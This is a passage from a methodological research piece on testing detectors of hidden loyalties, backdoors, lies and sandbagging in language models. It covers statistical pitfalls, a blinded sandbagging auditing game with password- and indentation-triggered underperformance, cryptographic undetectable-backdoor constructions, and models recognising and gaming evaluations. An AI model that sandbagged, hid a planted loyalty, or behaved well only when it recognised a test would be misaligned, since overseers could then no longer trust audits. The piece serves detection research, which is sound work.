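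The organisers later checked this for several teams in the February 2021 round. Scanners often did better on the training models than on the test models, and three early submissions from one team did very well on the training models but poorly on the others. But test results were not significantly better than holdout results, so the restrictions seem to have worked. The language-model rounds had no holdout set, so the organisers could not have made the same check there. One of those rounds had 11 training models and 136 test models.

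The secret test sets measured only how well a scanner worked on models from the same round, and protecting them did not make the scanners general. When the organisers ran scanners from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two, most transferred weakly. One team's scanners from the last round also did well on models from the first and reasonably well on models from the second, but another strong team's did not.

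The secrecy was also temporary. According to *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025), the training, test and holdout models of each round can be downloaded from TrojAI's website. Researchers can still learn a good deal from these models, but readers now have to trust that the developers of a new scanner did not tune it on the test set.

xero91 took the opposite approach and hid the answers. The ten loyal models and their controls are public, but the release gives only the category of each principal. Researchers therefore cannot tune a detector to the principals' names unless they work them out. They might do so by comparing a loyal model with its control, or just by questioning it, since black-box tests often found some of these loyalties. Nobody limits or counts the attempts.

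Withholding the principals' names is a reasonable safeguard when a detector has to identify the principal, until someone publishes the names. It does not help when a detector only has to separate loyal models from clean ones, because the release labels every model as loyal or clean.

### A strict split for lie detectors

Within each TrojAI round, the test and holdout models were broadly of the same kind. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a detector's score falls when the test cases are of a different kind.

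The dataset contains about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models, in 12 settings designed to provoke lies. In one setting, a model chose a worse chess move after learning that it would be shut down if it played too well. In another, a model speaking for a drug company blamed a recall on faulty packaging instead of contamination. An answer was a candidate lie if it contradicted what the model had said when asked neutrally. GPT-5 then judged the cases and removed borderline ones.

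Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether the assistant in a transcript had lied, using half the types of lie for training and the other half for testing. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the training types. On the other types it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, and longer training did not close the gap. If AUROC on those types also started at 0.60, between 57 and 71 per cent of the gain did not carry over to them. The true loss may be larger, because the team reports that the fine-tuned detectors barely beat simple prompting on new types of lie. Larger models that had only been prompted often did better than the fine-tuned detectors.

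If the researchers had split the transcripts at random, every type of lie would have appeared in both the training and test sets. The result would probably have been close to 0.95, and nobody would have known that the detector worked much worse on unfamiliar lies.

Detectors mostly transferred to cases that resembled their training data on the surface. Those trained on one kind of false claim of inability also detected deliberately weak chess moves, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Training on several types of lie did not improve transfer either, but PEFTGuard did better after training on several attacks.

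The labels may explain part of the drop. GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them when it reviewed them, and 46 per cent in a setting that tested whether models favour messages they believe to be their own. Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that a model playing a role may not treat what it says as false. The detectors may therefore have learned somewhat different meanings of "lie" in different settings. Researchers who plant loyalties have more reliable labels because they know which models they trained to be loyal, but they still have to check that each loyalty shows in the model's behaviour.

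The experiment clearly shows the large drop that the sampling view predicts under strict separation. It supports that view of loyalty detectors only by analogy, because its detectors looked for lies rather than loyalties and judged transcripts rather than models.

### A procedure for testing loyalty detectors

Researchers can prevent most of these leaks by following five steps.

1. Divide the models into families before building the detector, and put each family entirely in the training set or the test set. Models that share an installed loyalty, a set of training conversations or a control belong to the same family. If the claim is about new base models, so do all models with the same base.
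2. Choose the layer, threshold, prompt and steering strength using only the training families.
3. Write down the main measure, the rule for choosing a configuration and the result that would count as success.
4. Fix the detector and score the test families once.
5. Report every configuration, including those that failed.

Researchers still need models on which to compare settings in the second step, and nested validation provides them without using the test set. Suppose there are five training families. The researcher sets one aside and uses the other four to choose a layer. For each layer, they train a probe on three of the four families and score it on the fourth, rotating until each of the four has been used for scoring. They pick the layer with the best average score, retrain the probe on all four families, fix the threshold and score the probe on the family set aside at the start. Repeating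 this for each family gives five scores. With 30 layers, choosing the layers takes 5 × 4 × 30 = 600 probes and the final scores take five more, which is practical because probes take little compute to train.

The five scores measure the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. In the earlier example of 30 useless layers, the inner comparison might still select a layer that scored about 0.70 there, but that layer would average 0.5 in the outer test.

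The final test is still needed after nested validation. If the five scores are disappointing, the researcher will probably change the method and run it again, and enough changes would inflate these scores too. The test families protect against this only if the researcher uses them once. If the detector fails on them and the researcher revises it in response, the next version needs new test models.

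Readers can more easily trust that a researcher kept the held-out cases out of tuning if someone else holds the test models. A separate team could choose the principals and training recipes for these models, keep those choices secret, and run other people's detectors on the models, as NIST did in TrojAI. This would combine TrojAI's hidden models with the information barrier of the blind auditing game.

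Reporting every configuration also lets readers see how many the researcher tried, which they need to know to judge whether the best result is significant. In the 30-layer example, a layer chosen in advance would need an AUROC of about 0.66 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, while the best of 30 would need about 0.79.

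## What a negative result can and cannot establish

A detector that has gone through all five steps may still find nothing in a model. If researchers trained the model to have a hidden loyalty, the detector has missed it, and they need to find out why. If nobody knows whether the model has a hidden loyalty, the result is a clean scan, and the auditor needs to know how far it should lower their suspicion.

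### Explaining a miss

Suppose a researcher tunes a probe on models loyal to other suppliers, tests it on held-out models loyal to Tarrow and gets an AUROC of about 0.5. Perhaps the models represent loyalties to different suppliers in unrelated ways, which would count against the foothold view. But the researcher would get the same score if the Tarrow loyalty never took hold, if the probe read the wrong layer or was the wrong kind of classifier, or if the experiment had too few models.

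The easiest thing to check is whether the models learned the intended behaviour. *What happens when a collusion probe only finds a thin signal* distinguishes a construction label, which records what the experimenter built into a case, from a behavioural label. A researcher who calls a model loyal because its training data favoured Tarrow is using a construction label. If half the models with that label never learned to favour Tarrow, even a perfect detector of loyalty would have an AUROC of only 0.75, because it would rank that half against the clean models at random.

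Lamerton and Roger ruled this out by measuring how often their models showed the loyalty. They also trained a fixed-trigger backdoor under matched conditions, and it reached about 100 per cent activation in fewer than 1,000 samples. The loyalty took much longer to install. They attribute the delay to the loyalty's complexity rather than to low-rank training, because the same setup installed the simpler backdoor quickly.

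If the behaviour is present, the next step is a positive control, a test that should succeed if the method works. Here, that is a probe trained on the new principal, Tarrow. The researcher trains several Tarrow models and matched controls with different seeds, then trains a probe on some of the pairs and tests it on the others, using the same layer and kind of classifier as before. If this probe scores 0.95, the layer contains something that distinguishes the Tarrow models, and the original probe failed because it did not transfer. If it also scores 0.5, although the models clearly favour Tarrow, the layer or the method is at fault and the transfer test was uninformative.

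The researcher should also confirm that the same procedure does not separate clean pairs, such as the recipe models that recommend butter or oil. Otherwise, a high score on Tarrow and a chance-level score on transfer may mean only that each training run changed its model in its own arbitrary way.

A detector may appear not to generalise because the study used too few models. If there are too few training principals, the probe may not learn what loyalties have in common, which the researcher can check by adding more principals. A small number of test models can also leave the detector's accuracy too uncertain to rule out good transfer. Ranking three of five pairs correctly looks close to chance, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for accuracy runs from 15 to 95 per cent. With 25 correct out of 50, the interval is 36 to 64 per cent, which excludes good transfer.

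| Explanation for a chance-level score | Check | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The loyalty never took hold | Compare the model's choices with its control's | The model favours the principal no more than the control does |
| Wrong layer or method | Train a probe on the new principal itself | This probe also fails, although the behaviour is present |
| Too few models | Add training principals and test pairs | Transfer improves, or the confidence interval was too wide to exclude it |
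| No shared representation | All of the above | The new principal's own probe works, but transfer stays near chance as principals are added |

Even the last result would apply only to the kinds of probe and layer tested. A different detector might find something that loyalties have in common.

The lie detectors that Hopkins and colleagues tested had passed a similar control, because they worked well on the types of lie in their training data. According to Anthropic's summary, the team also wanted to test whether earlier detectors had failed because they learned the wrong features from lies that the model under test had not produced itself. The team therefore trained each detector on lies from the model under test, but the detectors still transferred poorly to other types of lie, which makes that explanation much less likely. A stricter positive control would also have trained detectors on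 the held-out types of lie, in case those are harder to detect however a detector is trained.

### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose an auditor sends a model 30 prompts and sees no sign of a loyalty. If each prompt has the same chance *p* of producing a sign, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)³⁰. This falls below 5 per cent when *p* exceeds

1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

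The auditor can therefore conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that this way of prompting produces a sign of a hidden loyalty less than 9.5 per cent of the time. The auditor cannot infer from this how likely the model is to have a hidden loyalty, or how often one would show under other prompts.

Lamerton and Roger's audits had many such results, with no detections in 30 completions from models they knew to be loyal. Each set of 30 came from ten prompts sampled three times, so the completions were not fully independent. If the three samples of a prompt always agreed, there would be only ten independent trials, and the bound would rise to 26 per cent.

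A model can often act on a loyalty that auditors rarely elicit. When the auditors knew the principal but not the activation condition, the static techniques detected the loyalty in 2 of 450 completions from the three models with diluted training data. The same models showed the loyalty in 55.5 to 64.5 per cent of conversations that met the condition.

To get from a clean scan to the probability of a loyalty, the auditor needs three more numbers: the probability before the scan, *π*, the detector's sensitivity, *s*, and its false-positive rate, *f*. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the model is loyal after a clean scan is

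*π*(1 − *s*) / [*π*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *π*)(1 − *f*)].

If the prior probability of a hidden loyalty is 1 per cent, and the scan has a sensitivity of 40 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the probability after a negative result is 0.006/0.9465, or 0.63 per cent. The negative result has lowered the probability by only about a third. With a sensitivity of 95 per cent, the probability falls to 0.05 per cent. The table also covers two higher priors at the same false-positive rate.

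| Probability before the scan | After a clean scan, sensitivity 40% | After a clean scan, sensitivity 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.63% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 0.58% |
| 50% | 39% | 5.0% |

A developer could truthfully say that a model had passed a scan and that the chance of it having a hidden loyalty was below 1 per cent, even if almost all of that confidence came from the prior. Nobody has a good estimate of that prior, so the factor by which the scan changes the odds, (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*), is more informative to report. Here it is 0.63 for the weaker detector and 0.05 for the stronger one.

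Researchers also have to estimate the sensitivity, usually from a few model organisms. If a detector flags all ten, its measured sensitivity is 100 per cent, but a detector with a true sensitivity of 74 per cent would do as well about one time in 20. Ten successes therefore support only the claim that the sensitivity is above 74 per cent. At 74 per cent, a clean scan lowers a 1 per cent prior probability of a hidden loyalty to 0.28 per cent, whereas at 100 per cent it would lower it to zero.

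Even this bound applies only to models like the ten tested. If five came from one training recipe and five from another, the experiment covers two recipes. Success on both supports only the claim that the detector works on more than 22 per cent of recipes. That claim also assumes that researchers chose the two at random from the recipes attackers might use, which is not how they choose them.

The range of recipes a detector works on can matter more than how well it works on them. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of loyalties from familiar recipes but only 5 per cent of those from unfamiliar recipes, the same rate at which it flags clean models. If the attacker is equally likely to have used either kind of recipe, the overall sensitivity is 50 per cent, and a negative result lowers the probability of a hidden loyalty from 1 to 0.53 per cent. Perfect sensitivity to familiar recipes would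 lower it only to 0.50 per cent.

### A blinded failure

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested what auditors conclude when they do not know which models are sandbagging, or hiding their true abilities during tests. Sandbagging involves no principal, so it is not a hidden loyalty, but the auditors faced a similar problem in telling deliberate behaviour from ordinary weakness.

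A red team prepared five models for the main game, two of which were sandbaggers. Cedar, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, imitated a much smaller Llama model unless its input began with a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and only when its tool descriptions had the usual four-space indentation rather than two-space. The password and the two-space indentation let the red team prove that each model could do more than it normally showed, which confirmed that it was sandbagging.

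The other three models were harmless, but the red team had made them look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning, and Yew was a copy of the small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing.

A blue team of three or four people spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes for deception. They classified only one model, Oak, correctly. They also flagged all three harmless models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was a sandbagger. In a second phase of up to 80 person-hours, they could also train the models, and they classified two correctly.

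These scores are too small a sample to prove that the methods were worse than guessing. Tossing a coin for each model would get at most one right about 19 per cent of the time. The blue team probably exaggerated its confidence, because it could win only by assigning at least 90 per cent confidence to a sandbagger. The reasons for the individual mistakes are more informative than the scores.

Cedar's high probe scores on many tasks in the first phase were good evidence about the model, but the blue team did not trust the probes enough to act on them. On Baobab and Oak, double negatives raised the probe scores spuriously. As a sensible positive control, the team instructed each model to sandbag and checked whether its probe score rose. Oak's score did not rise, so the team disregarded the probe on that model instead of treating a low score as reassurance.

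The researchers were less careful with a later null result. In the second phase, they trained every model except Yew on a single correct answer to a task and looked for an unusually large improvement. Cedar showed one, and their confidence that it was sandbagging rose from 25 to 96 per cent. They trained Oak only on other tasks because they ran out of time for the hacking exercises. When its hacking did not improve, they lowered their confidence that it was sandbagging from 93 to 49 per cent. After the game, they found that training on a hacking example would have raised its score by about 35 percentage points. Oak was sandbagging selectively, which their test could not detect, yet the null result made them less suspicious of it.

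Taylor and colleagues conclude that a red team can defeat black-box detection by training a strong model to imitate a weak one, but not that sandbagging is undetectable. They consider probes promising, and in an easier trial game, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers without flagging any of three harmless models. They give no detection rates because the two games had only ten models and one blue team. They also warn that the methods that looked promising once everyone knew the answers might not have helped during the game.

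The most practical finding was that sandbagging was easier to remove than to detect. Training on one correct demonstration restored full performance on every task where a model had sandbagged, but it sometimes improved harmless models too. How to apply this to a loyalty is less clear, because the auditor may have no obvious demonstration to use. A hacking exercise has a correct solution, but a choice between two similar price quotes for paper may not.

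### Theorems about undetectable backdoors

The blue team's failure leaves open whether better methods would have succeeded. For some backdoors, there is a mathematical argument that no practical method would. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a client, such as a bank, that pays an outside company to train a classifier. The company returns one with a backdoor and keeps a secret key, which lets it slightly alter any loan application so that the classifier reverses its decision.

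Let *h* be a classifier from honest training and *h̃* one with the backdoor. A detector *A* outputs 1 when it judges a classifier to have a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every detector that runs in a practical amount of time,

|Pr[*A*(*h̃*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*h*) = 1]|

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial as the problem grows. "Practical" here means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial. In terms of sensitivity and false-positive rate, the two are almost equal for every practical detector, so no scan provides useful evidence.

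Goldwasser and colleagues prove three results of this kind.

| Which models | What the detector can see | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Answers to queries | One-way functions exist |
| Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | Weights and training data | Certain problems about lattices are hard |
| Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU features | Weights and training data | Finding a certain hidden pattern in random data (sparse PCA) is hard |

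A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on such functions. The proof for any classifier uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The attacker adds a signature checker to the classifier. If part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the checker changes the output. An auditor without the key cannot feasibly find even one input on which the original and the altered classifier differ.

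The cosine result uses a network of the form

*h*(*x*) = sign(Σᵢ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ))).

An honest trainer draws the numbers in each *g*ᵢ at random and trains only the weights *w*ᵢ. The attacker does the same, but draws each *g*ᵢ from a distribution with a secret pattern. Adding the key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and so changes the classification. Telling the patterned numbers from random ones would require solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible, even for quantum computers.

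These theorems show that someone can build backdoors that no practical scan detects. They do not show that every planted behaviour is undetectable, and there are reasons to think that an ordinary fine-tuned loyalty is not. Fine-tuning adjusts a model to fit examples, and nothing in that process hides the adjustment behind a hard mathematical problem. Goldwasser and colleagues think that attacks which poison the training data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable.

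The results showing that a backdoor can be hidden from an auditor who has the weights also apply only to networks with a single random hidden layer. Language models have many layers, and developers train all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call this construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. Their signature method works for any classifier, but they did not try to hide the signature checker from someone who reads the weights.

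A useful loyalty would also be hard to fit to the definition of an undetectable backdoor, because the inputs that activate such a backdoor must be vanishingly rare in ordinary use. The Tarrow loyalty activates on ordinary large orders, which an auditor can write as easily as a buyer can. An auditor could run 40 close contests and flag the assistant if Tarrow won at least 27. This test would distinguish a win rate of 80 per cent from one of 50 per cent, with about a 2 per cent chance of error in each direction. Tarrow could avoid this by printing a signed code on its quotes and having the assistant favour it only when the code is present, but the loyalty would then be a backdoor with a trigger and would not work without the code. A broad loyalty, which *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes as a general goal, is even less like a classifier that reverses one decision.

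Later work has weakened some of these reservations. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends to language models the guarantee that an auditor with the weights cannot detect the backdoor, but only if honest training also ends with an obfuscation step that makes the program unreadable. An auditor could refuse to approve a model obfuscated in this way. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar guarantee for ordinary pre-trained image classifiers whose weights the attacker edits directly.

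In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove that no detector can work against all attackers without assumptions about them, except when the set of possible inputs is very small. They add that detection can still work in specific scenarios. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) considers a defender facing a randomly chosen trigger and shows that, with limited computing power, defence can be easier than learning the task itself. Defence becomes impossible when the class of models is rich enough to allow obfuscation. Both results make a detector's success depend on what the attacker does, so they fit the sampling view better than the claim that testing is pointless.

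### When a model recognises the test

Relying on a clean behavioural scan also means assuming that the model behaves in the test as it would in use. A model with a hidden loyalty that can recognise tests, an ability called evaluation awareness, could behave impartially until the test is over.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. For each model, they selected up to five questions about where a transcript came from, out of a pool of 20. The model read transcripts and answered these questions, and a transcript's score was the share of answers that indicated an evaluation. AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest.

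Part of the models' success may come from recognising a writing style. In a separate experiment with six models, which model wrote the real-use transcripts explained 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores. Every judge rated transcripts from Claude models as more typical of real use than those from other models. Li and colleagues partly corrected for this, and the models still did much better than chance.

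A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues note that spoken suspicion is only a lower bound on awareness, so an auditor cannot rule awareness out by searching transcripts for remarks about tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also found the distinction in activations, where linear probes separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in all six models. The AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer, though choosing the best layer may have inflated that figure.

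A model that recognises a test may not behave differently because of it. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, treats the effect on safety-relevant behaviour as a separate question. Even if this effect doesn't arise by itself, an attacker could train a model to show its loyalty only when nothing suggests a test.

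Suppose a loyal model recognises a share *a* of the auditor's prompts as tests and suppresses the loyalty on all of them. If the loyalty would show on a share *d* of the same prompts in real use, the auditor sees it on only a share (1 − *a*)*d*. With no detections in 30 independent trials, the auditor can bound (1 − *a*)*d* below 9.5 per cent. But *d* could be as high as 47 per cent if *a* is 80 per cent, and the audit gives no bound on *d* if the model recognises every prompt.

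Evaluation awareness probably does not explain Lamerton and Roger's failed audits. When the right condition was present, their models showed the loyalty in about 70 per cent of artificial test conversations, so the models were not suppressing it whenever a conversation looked like a test. The auditors did not know the condition or the principal, which is enough to explain the failures. A more capable model could also hide its loyalty when it recognises a test, so auditors would face both problems.

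### What negative results are good for

A few misses can still be enough to refute a broad claim. Suppose the maker of a detector says that it catches at least 95 per cent of hidden loyalties, whoever the principal is. Researchers test it on five new principals, confirm that all five models are loyal and find that it misses three. If the claim were true, three or more misses would happen about once in 860 such experiments. These five tests are therefore enough to reject the claim, though even ten successes could not have established it.

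Researchers can also use misses to rank detectors, which takes fewer models than measuring sensitivity precisely. Suppose two detectors with the same false-positive rate examine the same 20 loyal models. The first catches 14, including nine that the second misses, and the second catches 6, including one that the first misses. If the detectors were equally good, a split at least as uneven as nine to one, in either direction, would occur about 2 per cent of the time. The ranking may change on models from another recipe, as it did for the tools in AuditBench, but it gives an auditor a reason to choose one detector for models of the kind tested.

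A clean scan can put a tight limit on a behaviour if the auditor specifies the behaviour exactly. Suppose an auditor sends the procurement assistant 1,000 close contests for orders above £10,000 and assigns the suppliers' names to the quotes at random. A fair assistant would choose Tarrow about half the time. If the procurement assistant chooses Tarrow 505 times, the 95 per cent confidence interval is 47.4 to 53.6 per cent. Provided that the assistant behaves the same way outside the test, this rules out the original loyalty, which would produce about 800 choices of Tarrow, and any preference large enough to matter much on such orders.

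A buyer may care less about whether an assistant has any hidden loyalty than about whether it will favour one supplier on large orders. Auditors can answer that narrower question fairly well by testing the finished model, but may not be able to answer it at all from records of the training data. This is the strongest reply to the provenance view's doubts about examining finished models.

### How to word a null result

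A report of a negative result should state what the auditors tested, show that the method could have succeeded and give the bound with its conditions. For a probe that fails to transfer, a suitable wording with invented figures would be:

Probes tuned on models loyal to nine suppliers ranked 25 of 50 new pairs correctly (50 per cent; 95 per cent confidence interval 36 to 64). Every loyal model in the new pairs chose its supplier in at least 70 per cent of close contests. Probes tuned on the new suppliers themselves, at the same layer, ranked 47 of 50 held-out pairs correctly and did not separate clean models whose training differed in unrelated ways. Linear probes tuned on these nine suppliers therefore transfer poorly, if at all, to new suppliers at this layer. Probes tuned on more suppliers, or other kinds of detector, might still transfer.

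For a clean scan of the procurement assistant:

The auditors found no preference for Tarrow Paper in this version of the assistant. In 1,000 independent comparisons of close quotes for orders above £10,000, with supplier names assigned at random, it chose Tarrow 505 times (50.5 per cent; 95 per cent confidence interval 47.4 to 53.6). The same test flagged all ten models that the auditors had trained on demonstrations to favour a supplier, which supports a sensitivity above 74 per cent for models of that kind. It also flagged 1 of 20 matched controls. The auditors did not test smaller orders, other suppliers or other installation methods, and they do not know whether the assistant recognised the requests as a test. The result limits how strongly the assistant could favour Tarrow under these conditions, but it does not establish that the assistant has no hidden loyalty.
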